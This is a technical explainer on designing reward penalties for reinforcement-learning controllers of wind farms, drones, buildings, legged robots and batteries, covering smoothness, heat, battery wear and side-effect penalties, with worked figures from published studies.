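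#### A limit on noise

Noise has a limit that the designer doesn't have to choose, because regulators set one. Operators usually comply by turning down their turbines, which wastes wind. In *Noise Steering* (2026), de Frutos, Corban and colleagues trained a controller to set both the direction and the power of six simulated turbines while keeping a nearby area below 40 decibels. Their reward combines a power term, a charge above a limit and several smoothness penalties:

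$$r = \frac{\sum_i P_i}{P_{\text{greedy}}} - \alpha \max(0,\ L - 40) - \beta_1 \lVert \Delta\gamma \rVert - \beta_2 \lVert \Delta P_S \rVert - \beta_3 \lVert P - P_S \rVert$$

The first term is the farm's power as a share of what it would produce if every turbine faced the wind at full power. $L$ is the highest sound level anywhere in the protected area. The $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ terms penalize changes in the turbines' directions and power settings, and the $\beta_3$ term penalizes asking a turbine for power it isn't producing. The three $\beta$ terms reduced oscillation during training.

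A turbine is loudest in front of and behind its rotor and quietest to the side. In strong wind, the controller pointed the edges of the rotors towards the protected area and reduced the output of one turbine, the middle one in the nearer row. In steady winds, the farm met the noise limit with an average power loss of 2 per cent, rising to 7.7 per cent at the highest wind speed. Reducing the output of all the turbines equally lost 17 per cent on average.

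De Frutos and colleagues then ran the same controller in a more detailed simulator with turbulent wind:

| Strategy | Time below 40 dB | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| No noise control | 47.0% | 0 |
| All turbines turned down equally | 69.5% | 18.1% |
| Learned controller | 91.7% | 7.4% |

The learned controller was better on both measures but still exceeded the limit a twelfth of the time. During the strongest wind it reached 41.0 decibels and was back under 40 within six seconds. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the regulator averages noise.

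The power savings would be smaller at most real sites, because the simulated wind always blew along the rows and the limit was strict for this farm. De Frutos and colleagues cite an estimate that noise limits and similar restrictions reduce the median French wind farm's annual production by only 2.8 per cent.

### Charging for changes in the commands

A smoothness penalty needs no sensor, because the training program always has the controller's commands. The simplest version subtracts $\lambda \lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2$ from the reward at each step, where $a_t$ is the command. The CAPS method from the drone experiments puts the charge into the training update instead. Mysore and colleagues argue that a network learns from a reward only indirectly, through an estimate of future rewards that may be poor. The commands are the network's own output, so training can adjust them directly. CAPS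 maximises

$$J - \lambda_T \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert - \lambda_S \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t) \rVert$$

where $J$ is the usual training objective and $\pi(s)$ is the command the controller gives in situation $s$. The $\lambda_T$ term charges for different commands at successive steps. For the $\lambda_S$ term, the program adds a little random noise to the sensor readings to make a similar situation, $\bar{s}_t$, and charges for responding to it differently. This discourages the controller from reacting to sensor noise.

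The drone needed both terms. With only the $\lambda_T$ term, the motor commands in flight were nearly seven times as rough as with both. With only the $\lambda_S$ term, the drone drew little current but tracked poorly, with an average error of 14.85 degrees per second.

Filtering the commands on their way to the motors is common with PID, but it can make a learned controller perform worse. Mysore and colleagues added filters to an already well-trained controller on their one-number problem. Some filters caused mild overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned how the plant responds to its commands, and a filter changes that response. Including the filter in training worked on some simple tasks when the network also received a history of past readings, but it did not work on the drone.

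#### Two newer penalties

The noisy situations that CAPS makes up may never occur in practice, so it can prevent the controller from reacting sharply where it should. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, propose a replacement called ASAP. It treats two situations as similar if both could have followed from the same previous one. A second output of the network, $\pi_P$, learns to predict the next command from the previous situation, and training pulls the actual command towards the prediction:

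$$L_S = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi_P(s_{t-1}) \rVert^2$$

The method adds a second charge, which Kwak and Hwang took from earlier work:

$$L_T = \left\lVert \frac{d_{t+1} - d_t}{\epsilon + \tanh(d_{t+1} + d_t)} \right\rVert^2, \qquad d_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$$

where $d_t$ is the change in the command at step $t$.

The top of the fraction is zero if the command rises or falls at a steady rate, so a steady ramp costs nothing. The bottom is close to zero if the command has returned to where it was two steps earlier, which makes pointless back-and-forth movement very expensive. (The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.)

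Across six standard simulated tasks, ASAP reduced oscillation by an average of 43.3 per cent with PPO and 27.9 per cent with another training algorithm, SAC. When a simulated robot arm reached for a target, its average distance from the target also fell, from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. In a cube-lifting task, the average score hardly changed, but the spread between runs doubled. Kwak and Hwang think that in some runs the penalty limited the variety of movements too much for the controller to learn the task.

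Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2025), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the charge in the reward and compared three versions:

$$\lambda\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2, \quad \lambda\lVert a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2} \rVert^2, \quad \lambda\lVert a_t - 3a_{t-1} + 3a_{t-2} - a_{t-3} \rVert^2$$

The three versions of the penalty correspond to the first, second and third derivatives of the command. The first penalizes any change. The second exempts steady ramps, and the third also exempts ramps that steepen at a constant rate. The controller receives its last three commands as extra inputs because the penalty for a new command depends on earlier ones.

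The table gives some results for ASAP and the third-derivative penalty, all with PPO. The two papers measure roughness differently, so the last column allows only an approximate comparison.

| Penalty | Simulated task | Score without | Score with | Change in roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | One-legged hopper | 2,902 | 2,691 | −90% |
| ASAP | Two-legged walker | 2,654 | 3,128 | −80% |
| Third derivative | Running (HalfCheetah) | 1,052 | 725 | −79% |
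| Third derivative | One-legged hopper | 1,977 | 1,379 | −77% |
| Third derivative | Lunar lander | 204 | 230 | −58% |

Scores on the hopper and walker vary so much between runs that those differences could be chance. The 31 per cent loss on the running task is much larger than the variation between runs there, and is hard to call modest. On the same task, the first-derivative penalty lowered the score by only 6 per cent and still reduced roughness by 59 per cent.

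Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the third derivative is the best choice, but their comparison favours it. They judged smoothness by the third derivative, which is what that penalty reduces. They also gave all three penalties the same weight, 0.1. For a command that flips between +1 and −1 at every step, the squared first, second and third differences are 4, 16 and 64, so the third-derivative penalty is sixteen times as large as the first-derivative penalty. A first-derivative penalty with a larger weight might have done as well.

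#### Smoothness in building control

The most practical result in that paper is that the third-derivative penalty reduced equipment switching by 60 per cent in a simulated building with two heating and cooling zones. Ahmed and colleagues infer from other research that less switching saves energy, but they did not report measuring the saving.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did measure energy in a later study, *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, which simulated a seven-zone office in Hebei, China. Every five minutes the controller sets each zone's fan to off, low, medium or high. The reward already included penalties for discomfort and electricity, and the researchers added a linear or logarithmic penalty for changing the fan settings.

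The form of the penalty affects which movements the controller favors. Going from off to high is a change of three settings. A squared penalty is 9 for one jump and 3 in total for three separate steps, so it encourages many small moves. A linear penalty is 3 either way. A logarithmic penalty, $\log(1 + \text{change})$, is 1.39 for the jump and 2.08 for the three steps, so it encourages a few large moves. A linear penalty suits a damper that wears with the distance it travels. A penalty closer to the logarithmic one is probably better for a motor that wears each time it starts.

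Yang and colleagues tested the charges on their new controller and nine others. These are some of the results for the linear charge. "Dissatisfied" is the share of occupants who, according to a standard comfort formula, would be too hot or too cold. "Switching" is the sum of squared changes in the fan settings.

| Controller | Energy (kWh), without → with | Dissatisfied (%), without → with | Switching, without → with |
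|---|---|---|---|
| New controller | 138.0 → 137.6 | 7.1 → 7.2 | 6.9 → 2.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 149.4 → 155.0 | 9.9 → 12.8 | 8.4 → 4.2 |
| PPO | 154.8 → 159.7 | 12.4 → 13.6 | 9.8 → 4.0 |
| Model predictive control | 156.8 → 171.1 | 13.5 → 16.0 | 10.4 → 4.4 |

With a penalty on switching, the new controller switched 69 per cent less and performed almost as well. All nine others used more energy with the penalty, and eight of them left more occupants dissatisfied. Judged by these changes, most of the new controller's switching was unnecessary, while the others' switching had been improving their results.

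A likely reason is that the new controller predicts how the building's temperature will drift if the fans stay as they are, then compares each possible change with leaving them alone. It can therefore cool a room before people arrive and then leave the fan alone. A controller that waits for a room to warm up has to keep correcting, and a penalty on corrections makes it respond late. How much performance a controller loses by making fewer corrections therefore depends partly on what it can predict. Yang and colleagues did not measure wear, and they present longer equipment life only as a possibility.

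### How a term can fail

A penalty can be too small to matter, as Neuroflight's penalty for jumpy motor commands probably was. In the one-number plant, a penalty weight of 0.01 reduces effort by only 2 per cent.

A tiny penalty can still have an effect if nothing else in the objective opposes it. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller trained a controller on a real cart that swings a pole upright and balances it. The controller received a penalty of 0.01 for each step outside a narrow target zone and almost none for steps inside it. Once it could balance the pole well, they added a penalty of 0.00001 for every command other than "don't move". A step outside the zone was penalized a thousand times as much as a move, so the new penalty mainly affected the choice among commands that all kept the pole inside.

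The cart then moved visibly less. The pole's average lean fell from 0.60 to 0.54 degrees, although another 61 episodes of training may explain that. The largest deviation rose from 1.92 to 2.28 degrees, but it varied so much between test runs that the rise may be due to chance. Lange and colleagues judged the movement from recordings of the commands and did not report the electricity used.

Earlier in the same project, they had removed the penalty for leaning inside the target zone, which was wider then. The average lean rose from 0.77 to 0.85 degrees and kept growing. Because the controller never left the zone, the lean went unpenalized and training did not correct it, so they restored the penalty.

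A charge for moving can also be so large that the controller does not attempt its task. Suppose the pole hangs down and a swing-up takes 50 steps. With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.98, leaving the pole hanging forever costs $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$. Swinging it up costs about 0.32, plus 50 times the charge if the cart moves at every step, including after the pole is up. Once the charge exceeds about 0.0036, the policy with the lowest cost is to do nothing. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, which Lange and colleagues were using by the time they added their charge, the threshold rises to about 0.0095 because future costs count for more.

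Costs that the cart incurs even while standing still cause a different failure. Hitting the end of the track adds a cost of 1.0 and ends the episode. Lange and colleagues chose that figure so that even a controller that never reaches the target zone would expect a lower total cost, 0.5, by staying on the track. If a designer added 0.02 per step for the electricity that the equipment uses at rest, the cost of staying would rise to $0.03 \times 50 = 1.5$, and such a controller would minimize its total cost by crashing at once. A multiplier can also reach a harmful size without anyone choosing it. If the controller can't meet the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the task has little effect on the objective.

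The hardest failure to notice is when the controller satisfies a term in the objective without reducing the real cost. The load limit in the wind-farm study compares the highest load on any turbine with the highest under the baseline. If the three baseline loads are 100, 80 and 60, a limit set 10 per cent above the baseline maximum allows all three to reach 110. The load on the third turbine could therefore rise by 83 per cent without penalty.

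That study also limits only one kind of load, at the root of the blades, and estimates it from ten-minute averages. Åstrand and colleagues note that the averaging may filter out the effects of a turbine turning back and forth. A controller could therefore meet the limit while wearing out the motors and bearings used to turn the turbine. The researchers suggest checking the finished controllers with a method that counts individual load cycles and including several kinds of load in future training.

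The noise controller met its limit partly by sending the sound elsewhere. This is an improvement if the only nearby houses are in the protected area, but if people also live on another side of the farm, they may hear more noise at night even though the controller meets its limit. The reward also has no term for fatigue, although the controller turned one turbine 34 degrees away from the wind, further than Åstrand and colleagues allowed theirs to turn.

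## Costs that build up more slowly than training can see

Most of the side effects penalized so far appear almost as soon as the controller causes them, but a motor takes many minutes to heat up and a battery ages over years. Training episodes usually last seconds or minutes, so each one can end before the slower effects appear.

Adding a sensor doesn't solve this. Suppose a walking robot has a thermometer in each motor, and the designer subtracts the temperature from the reward. A simple model of one motor is

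$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - g\,(T - T_a)$$

where $T$ is the motor's temperature, $T_a$ the temperature around it, $P$ the heat produced in it, $C$ the heat needed to warm it by one degree, and $g$ the heat it loses for each degree above its surroundings. If $P$ stays the same, the motor settles at $T_a + P/g$.

*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) gives $C$ as 421 joules per degree for the motors of one four-legged robot. It also reports that 10 extra watts of heat eventually make a motor roughly twenty degrees hotter, which implies a $g$ of about 0.5 watts per degree. With these values, the simple model gives the following temperature rise.

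| Time since heating rose by 10 W | Extra temperature (°C) |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.5 |
| 5 minutes | 6 |
| 15 minutes | 13 |
| 1 hour | 20 |

In a 20-second episode, a gait that will eventually overheat the motor warms it only half a degree more than a gait that won't. The temperature penalty is nearly the same for both, so it provides almost no training signal to favor the cooler gait.

Longer episodes are of limited help because training discounts later losses. If the robot issues fifty commands a second and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, a loss one minute away has a weight of $0.99^{3000}$, or about one ten-trillionth. The designer could raise $\gamma$, but the training algorithm would then have to determine which of the 180,000 commands in an hour caused a shutdown at the end.

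### A robot that overheats in nineteen minutes

The robot was a Unitree Go2, which has a hip, thigh and calf motor in each leg and shuts down when any of the twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. Ségas and colleagues at Woven by Toyota first trained a baseline policy with the established DreamWaQ method, then a second policy with a new penalty for heat. They ran each policy until something stopped the robot.

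| Test | Policy | Room (°C) | Time (min) | Distance (km) | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, 5 kg load | Baseline | 22 | 19 | 1.1 | Motor overheated |
| Flat floor, 5 kg load | Thermal | 26 | 174 | 10.0 | Battery empty |
| Factory circuit, no load | Baseline | 23 | 111 | 6.2 | Motor overheated |
| Factory circuit, no load | Thermal | 25 | 193 | 11.2 | Battery empty |

With the load, the thermal policy drew 142 watts and the baseline drew 244. The robot uses about 44 watts before it takes a step, so the thermal policy used about half as much power for walking. The baseline stopped after 19 minutes because one motor was too hot, so energy alone doesn't explain the difference in endurance. At 244 watts, the charge that the thermal policy used would have lasted the baseline about 100 minutes.

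The baseline's reward already penalized mechanical power at the joints and uneven distribution of that power, but both penalties were poor proxies for heat. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by speed, so it is zero at a joint that holds up the body without moving. The current in the motor's windings still produces heat in proportion to the square of the torque. By the team's figures, a stationary thigh motor holding 5 newton-metres produces about 12 watts of heat.

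The baseline walked in a crouch, which requires steady torque at the knees. The thermal policy walked upright on straighter legs, although the team had removed a reward term for body height along with the two power terms.

### Charging for the temperature a gait leads to

When a robot changes how it walks, the measured temperatures of its motors hardly change at first, but the temperature at which each motor will eventually settle changes within a stride. Ségas and colleagues therefore penalised the predicted final temperatures.

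Predicting the motors' temperatures required a model of the whole robot, because the motors warm one another. The model has thirteen parts, one for each motor and one for the body, with heat flowing between neighbouring parts and out to the air. The heat each motor generates depends on its squared torque, friction that grows with joint speed, and the electronics. The model's 22 parameters were fitted to data from two runs of more than four hours each, in which a robot walked at various speeds, stood in awkward stances, carried an off-centre load and rested.

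Temperature readings alone can't determine those parameters, because doubling all the heat sources, heat capacities and rates of heat loss leaves the temperatures unchanged. The team therefore also measured electrical power. When they fitted the same model without the power data, they got an idle power of 18 watts for the robot, but they had measured 44 watts.

On 21 other runs, the model's average error was below 1 °C. The team had used nine of those runs to choose the model's structure, but the error on the remaining twelve was about the same. They included a second robot and loads up to 10 kilograms.

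For a steady gait, the predicted final temperatures come from setting the rate of change to zero:

$$\mathbf{A}\,T_{ss} = b, \qquad T_{ss} = \mathbf{A}^{-1} b$$

The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ describes how heat moves within the robot and leaves it, and $b$ contains the heat sources and the air temperature. During training, the program averages squared torque and joint speed over about a second, puts the averages into these equations and solves them in microseconds. The policy never receives a temperature reading.

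Walking faster cools the motors by moving more air over them, so the model takes the robot's speed as an input. The team used the commanded speed to prevent reward hacking. With the measured speed, a policy could presumably have lowered its predicted temperatures by walking faster than commanded.

#### Why the hottest joint matters

The program then has to turn twelve predicted temperatures into one penalty. It rescales each so that 40 °C counts as 0 and 80 °C as 1, treats anything cooler as 0, and combines them as

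$$\text{penalty} = \left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i^{\,20}\right)^{1/20}$$

where $x_i$ is the rescaled temperature of motor $i$. Raising to the twentieth power makes the hottest motors dominate. A plain maximum would give training a signal about one motor at a time, while this version also gives some weight to others that are nearly as hot.

Three invented gaits show why a sum or a variance would be a bad substitute.

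| Predicted motor temperatures | Average (°C) | Variance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 55 °C, six at 65 °C | 60 | 25 | 0.60 |
| Eleven at 55 °C, one at 90 °C | 58 | 94 | 1.10 |
| All twelve at 85 °C | 85 | 0 | 1.13 |

A penalty on the sum or average of the motor temperatures favours the gait with one motor at 90 °C, a temperature that would shut the robot down. A penalty on variance favours the gait with every motor at 85 °C, one degree below shutdown, because a policy can reduce variance by heating the cool motors. Only the penalty in the last column favours the gait that the robot can keep using.

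### How much the thermal model adds

A designer might get much of this benefit without a thermal model by penalising squared torque. Ségas and colleagues tried that in simulation, using the largest penalty weight at which the robot still learned to walk on all the training terrain. With a 5-kilogram load and air at 30 °C, the average predicted temperature of the hottest motor was 131 °C for the baseline, 80 °C with the squared-torque penalty and 72 °C with the thermal penalty they used on the robot.

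The simple squared-torque penalty achieved 51 of the 59 degrees of improvement. The remaining 8 degrees are useful because 80 °C is close to the shutdown temperature. They are also less certain, because the same model trained the thermal policy and scored the policies, and the endurance runs did not include a robot with the squared-torque penalty. A halved thermal penalty did no better than squared torque.

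On stairs, the thermal policy's error in following the commanded velocity rose by 18 to 19 per cent, or about 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second at a commanded 0.8. The squared-torque penalty had a similar effect, so the loss of accuracy probably comes from using less torque in general. On uphill slopes, the thermal policy finished closer to its intended endpoint than the baseline did, and nearly every simulated robot stayed upright.

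Each hardware test included only one run per policy. The room was cooler for the baseline both times, which put the thermal policy at a disadvantage. In simulation, the baseline's hottest predicted temperature with the load varied by about 14 °C between trained copies, so another copy might have lasted noticeably longer than 19 minutes, though it would be surprising if one lasted 174 minutes. The real robot also ran hotter than its simulation, by 4.6 °C with the load according to the thermal model.

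### Letting the policy read its temperatures

Two earlier methods included motor temperatures in the policy's inputs. Both come from a group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which used another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, and set a limit of 60 °C.

In March, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, penalised the rate of heating. Their rule for each motor is

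$$-\frac{dT}{dt} + \gamma_T\,(T_{\max} - T) \ge 0$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the limit and $\gamma_T$ a positive constant. A motor well below the limit may heat quickly, a motor at the limit may not heat at all, and one above it has to cool. The reward penalises violations. Because temperatures barely change in a 20-second episode, the team started many episodes with the motors already near or above the limit.

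A motor's rate of heating changes as soon as the robot's behavior does, but it also depends on how warm the motor already is. In the simple one-motor model, a good gait that would eventually bring the motor to 60 °C heats it by about 2 degrees a minute when it is at 30 °C. A bad gait that would bring it to 90 °C heats it by only a third of a degree a minute when it is already at 85 °C. Qian and colleagues reduced this problem by concentrating the penalty on motors near the limit.

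Their robot carried 3 kilograms for more than 26 minutes, until its battery ran out, while the policy without the thermal reward overheated a knee motor in 7 minutes. The robot also adopted much the same posture as the Go2, with a higher body and lower torques. But it walked cautiously even when its motors were cool, and the team acknowledges that this limits it on steep slopes and stairs.

The group tried to fix that in its May paper, *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They trained one network to walk well on difficult ground and then froze it. A second network reads the motor temperatures and adds corrections to the first one's commands. A penalty on the corrections keeps them small while the motors are cool, and a penalty on heating takes over as the motors approach their temperature limit.

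On a 650-metre outdoor route with slopes and stairs, the first network alone overheated a motor in about 5 minutes. With the corrections, the robot finished the route in about 13 minutes, and no motor reached 50 °C. In simulated trials that started with the motors at 58 °C, the robot with the corrections overheated less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the first network alone. This was partly because it turned away from the climb, drifting off course in about 70 per cent of the trials on stairs and 45 per cent of those on slopes.

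Wan and colleagues also trained a single network for both agile and heat-saving walking. When they applied the thermal penalty on difficult ground, the network learned to stand still. A version trained on nearly flat ground fell on the real stairs. They concluded that one network can't represent both kinds of walking. But the Go2's single network climbed a factory staircase 47 times on one battery, so the number of networks can't be the whole explanation. Both teams taught their robots to handle terrain before adding the thermal penalty, which suggests the form or size of the penalty made the difference.

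| | Qian and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Ségas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reads temperatures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalty applies to | Fast heating near the limit | Heating, more heavily in hot motors | Predicted final temperature, mainly of the hottest motors |
| Load | 3 kg | 3 kg | 5 kg |
| Without thermal training | 7 min | 5 min | 19 min |
| With thermal training | Over 26 min, battery empty | 13 min, route finished | 174 min, battery empty |

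The times are not comparable between columns, because the robots, loads and ground differed.

A controller that reads motor temperatures still has an advantage. The Go2 policy, which doesn't read them, limits heating even on a five-minute errand, when it has no need to, and it can't adjust to a hot day. Its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below shutdown in a 26 °C room, but final motor temperatures rise by at least one degree for each degree of air temperature, so that margin would be gone at 40 °C. Ségas and colleagues plan to add a separate program that slows the robot down when the model predicts overheating.

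### Why battery wear depends on whole cycles

A battery's wear takes far longer to appear than a motor's heat, and it doesn't go away when the machine rests. It also depends on the order in which things happen. Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation*, use a formula for one common lithium battery chemistry:

$$\Phi(\delta) = 5.24 \times 10^{-4}\,\delta^{2.03}$$

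Here $\delta$ is the depth of a charging cycle as a share of the battery's capacity, and $\Phi$ is the damage from one cycle. They multiply the damage by the battery's replacement cost to put wear in the same unit as the electricity bill. For a 10-kilowatt-hour battery that costs \$10,000, ignoring conversion losses, the formula gives these figures.

| Depth of cycle | Wear per cycle | Wear per kWh delivered |
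|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$0.05 | 4.9 cents |
| 25% | \$0.31 | 12.6 cents |
| 50% | \$1.28 | 25.7 cents |
| 80% | \$3.33 | 41.6 cents |

A 50 per cent cycle delivers as much energy as two 25 per cent cycles but does about twice the damage, which a flat charge per kilowatt-hour can't reflect. Suppose the charge is 25.7 cents and a kilowatt-hour sells for 30 cents more in the evening than it costs at night. An 80 per cent cycle then appears to earn 35 cents, but it loses 93 once the actual damage is counted. The most profitable depth is about 29 per cent, which earns 45 cents.

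Real batteries rarely follow neat cycles. Suppose the charge rises from 20 to 60 per cent, dips to 50 and then rises to 80. Battery engineers use rainflow counting, a method borrowed from the study of metal fatigue, which finds a full cycle of 10 per cent inside a half-cycle of 60. Counting each movement separately gives half-cycles of 40, 10 and 30 per cent. By the formula above, the estimated damage is 48 per cent higher with the rainflow count than with the separate movements.

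How much a battery wears when charging from 50 to 80 per cent depends on its charge level hours earlier. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. A controller that receives only the current charge and the electricity price lacks the information to predict battery wear.

### Making the cost of a cycle learnable

Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, supplied the missing information. Their controller also receives the charge level at the last three points where the battery switched between charging and discharging. At each step it pays for the amount by which its command deepens the current cycle:

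$$\text{charge}_t = \alpha e^{\beta |c_t + b_t - c^*|} - \alpha e^{\beta |c_t - c^*|}$$

where $c_t$ is the present charge level, $b_t$ the change the controller orders, and $c^*$ the level at the latest switch. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the type of battery. With the $\beta$ of 1.3 that they used, deepening a cycle from 70 to 80 per cent costs two and a half times as much as going from 0 to 10. When a small cycle inside a larger one is complete, the program drops its switching points and resumes measuring from the start of the larger cycle.

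For comparison, a second controller was trained with a flat charge per unit of energy, recalculated during training from the wear on the most recent run. Over 60 test days with real price and grid data, the cycle-based controller earned a higher total reward than the flat-charge controller on 73 per cent of days, and on 82 per cent when the cost of wear was doubled. Most of the gain came from less wear. On a sample day, the flat-charge controller made eight additional large cycles, some of them unprofitable.

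A stepped price is simpler. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) gives the formula, which divides the battery into slices and sets a higher price for each deeper slice. With four slices, the prices for the \$10,000 battery would be about 13, 39, 66 and 93 cents per kilowatt-hour. A controller that can earn 30 cents per kilowatt-hour would use only the first slice.

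Another approach is to train on a rough measure of wear and check the result with a better one. Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller that divides a grid operator's requests among several batteries. A reward based on full rainflow cycle counting would arrive only occasionally and long after the commands that caused the wear, so they used a substitute that discourages deep cycles at every step. They then checked the finished controller with full rainflow counting, which could have exposed a poor substitute, and found less wear than with simpler ways of sharing the work.

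Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues avoid the substitute by planning a whole day at once, in 96 quarter-hour steps. Their network proposes the schedule, and the program counts its cycles exactly by rainflow counting. This method doesn't give training a usable slope everywhere, so they combine exact slopes at the highest and lowest charge levels with approximate ones in between. The battery must end the day at the charge it started with, so no schedule leaves a cycle unfinished for the next day. For ten home batteries over a year, the network came within 3.33 per cent of a conventional solver's result in about a minute, compared with nearly ten hours for the solver.

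### What happens when the accounts omit ageing

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings*, show how large the omission can be. They used records from a commercial building in coastal China to simulate a controller that decides every hour whether to charge or discharge five stationary batteries and ten parked electric cars. The controller's costs include a flat rate for wear, which the program updates after each episode by counting that episode's cycles. The building also pays for the ageing of its own batteries that occurs with time alone.

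When Liu and colleagues left out battery ageing, the operating cost looked 34.44 per cent lower in summer and 31.58 per cent lower in winter. Their other figures imply a full summer cost of about 34,600 yuan over the twelve test days, so roughly 12,000 yuan of it was left out. Without any batteries, the cost would have been about 43,500 yuan. The batteries and cars therefore saved about 8,900 yuan, but a manager who ignored ageing would have calculated a saving of nearly 21,000.

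These figures measure the accounting error. They don't show how much money the controller saved by learning about ageing, because the study doesn't report the total cost, including wear, of a controller trained without that information.

A rate of battery wear that looks small in a short test can still be expensive. After the twelve summer days, the stationary batteries had 99.07 per cent of their capacity left, which Liu and colleagues describe as relatively healthy. If they kept losing 0.93 per cent every twelve days, they would reach 80 per cent, when the study retires them, in under nine months. They would last longer than that in the study's model, because it has batteries losing capacity fastest when new.

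Counting battery wear as a cost can greatly change how a controller uses a battery. *Impact of Battery Degradation on Market Participation of Utility-Scale Batteries* (Khalilisenobari and Wu, 2020) used a conventional optimiser to trade electricity with a 200 megawatt-hour battery on a simulated grid. The optimiser used the full permitted range of 160 megawatt-hours when wear was free, but bought only 12 megawatt-hours in a day when wear had a cost. Based on the paper's figures for battery price and lifetime, deep cycling causes about \$42 of wear per megawatt-hour, which the difference between day and night prices seldom covered.

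The same battery could also earn money by smoothing out small, rapid fluctuations on the grid. Those cycles are so shallow that the wear cost only about 1 per cent of the revenue, and Khalilisenobari and Wu suggest that future studies could ignore it. A designer who knows the cycles will be shallow can therefore sometimes leave ageing out of the objective.

### Relying on a prediction

The remedies for heat and ageing work the same way. The designer finds something that responds within an episode, such as torque or the depth of the current battery cycle, uses a model to predict the eventual loss from it, and penalizes the controller for that loss immediately. For heat, the penalty depends on the temperature at which the motors will settle. Battery damage doesn't level off, so the penalty applies to each addition to it.

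This makes the model part of the objective, so training will optimise for the model's mistakes too. Leaving out the heat that flows between the neighbouring calf and thigh motors sharply worsened the Go2 model's predictions. A policy trained with the version without this heat flow could have moved work to a motor that was hotter than the model predicted. The prediction also assumes that the robot keeps walking the same way, so it overstates the danger for a robot that stops every few minutes.

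Battery models differ even on whether splitting a deep cycle reduces damage. In the formula that Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues use, two 25 per cent cycles do about half the damage of one 50 per cent cycle. In the one that Kwon and Zhu use, the two shallower cycles do 45 per cent more damage than the deeper one, because an exponential gives even the shallowest cycle a minimum damage of $\alpha$. A controller trained on the first formula should split a deep cycle in two if it can, and one trained on the second should avoid doing so.

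Kwon and Zhu present their per-step costs as adding up to exactly the cost of the cycles, but the formula as printed starts from zero at each new cycle and so omits the minimum cost. Under the per-step formula, two 25 per cent cycles cost 16 per cent less than one 50 per cent cycle, whereas the per-cycle cost favours the single 50 per cent cycle. A designer could discover this reversal before training by calculating the cost of a few simple schedules both ways.

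That check can confirm that the program applies the penalty given by the battery model, but confirming the model itself requires ageing real batteries. Ségas and colleagues could compare their predicted temperatures with a real robot's in an afternoon. Laboratories test a battery meant to last ten years by speeding up its ageing with heat and constant cycling, so the designer has to assume that slower, ordinary use causes the same kind of damage.

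## Limiting harm from costs nobody listed

Designers can penalize motor heat or battery ageing only if they have thought of it. They can't list every possible harm, so researchers have also looked for ways to limit harm that nobody has listed. These methods need some other warning of possible harm, such as a complaint from a bystander or a sign that the machine is doing something its old controller never did.

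### Charging for lost options

A broken conveyor belt is bad for a factory because it gets in the way of almost any later job. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) relies on this. The designer picks some extra goals, which can be arbitrary, and the controller pays for changing how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward as

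$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $N$ the number of extra goals and $\varnothing$ the action of doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the controller could collect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

In the test world where a box blocks the way, suppose an extra goal gives a reward of 1 when the box reaches a certain square, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If doing nothing leaves the box five steps from that square, the goal's value is $0.9^5 = 0.59$. Pushing the box one square the wrong way adds two steps and lowers the value to 0.48, a difference of 0.11. Pushing it into a corner, where it stays for good, lowers the value to zero, a difference of 0.59. The designer doesn't have to specify that cornered boxes are bad to get this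 larger difference.

If a penalty depends only on whether the controller could restore the original state, breaking one vase puts that state out of reach and breaking a second adds no further penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) averages the loss of access over all possible states, so breaking the second vase increases the penalty. The paper compared several designs and found that both this measure and AUP's avoided the perverse incentives it tested for, provided the comparison was with doing nothing for one step.

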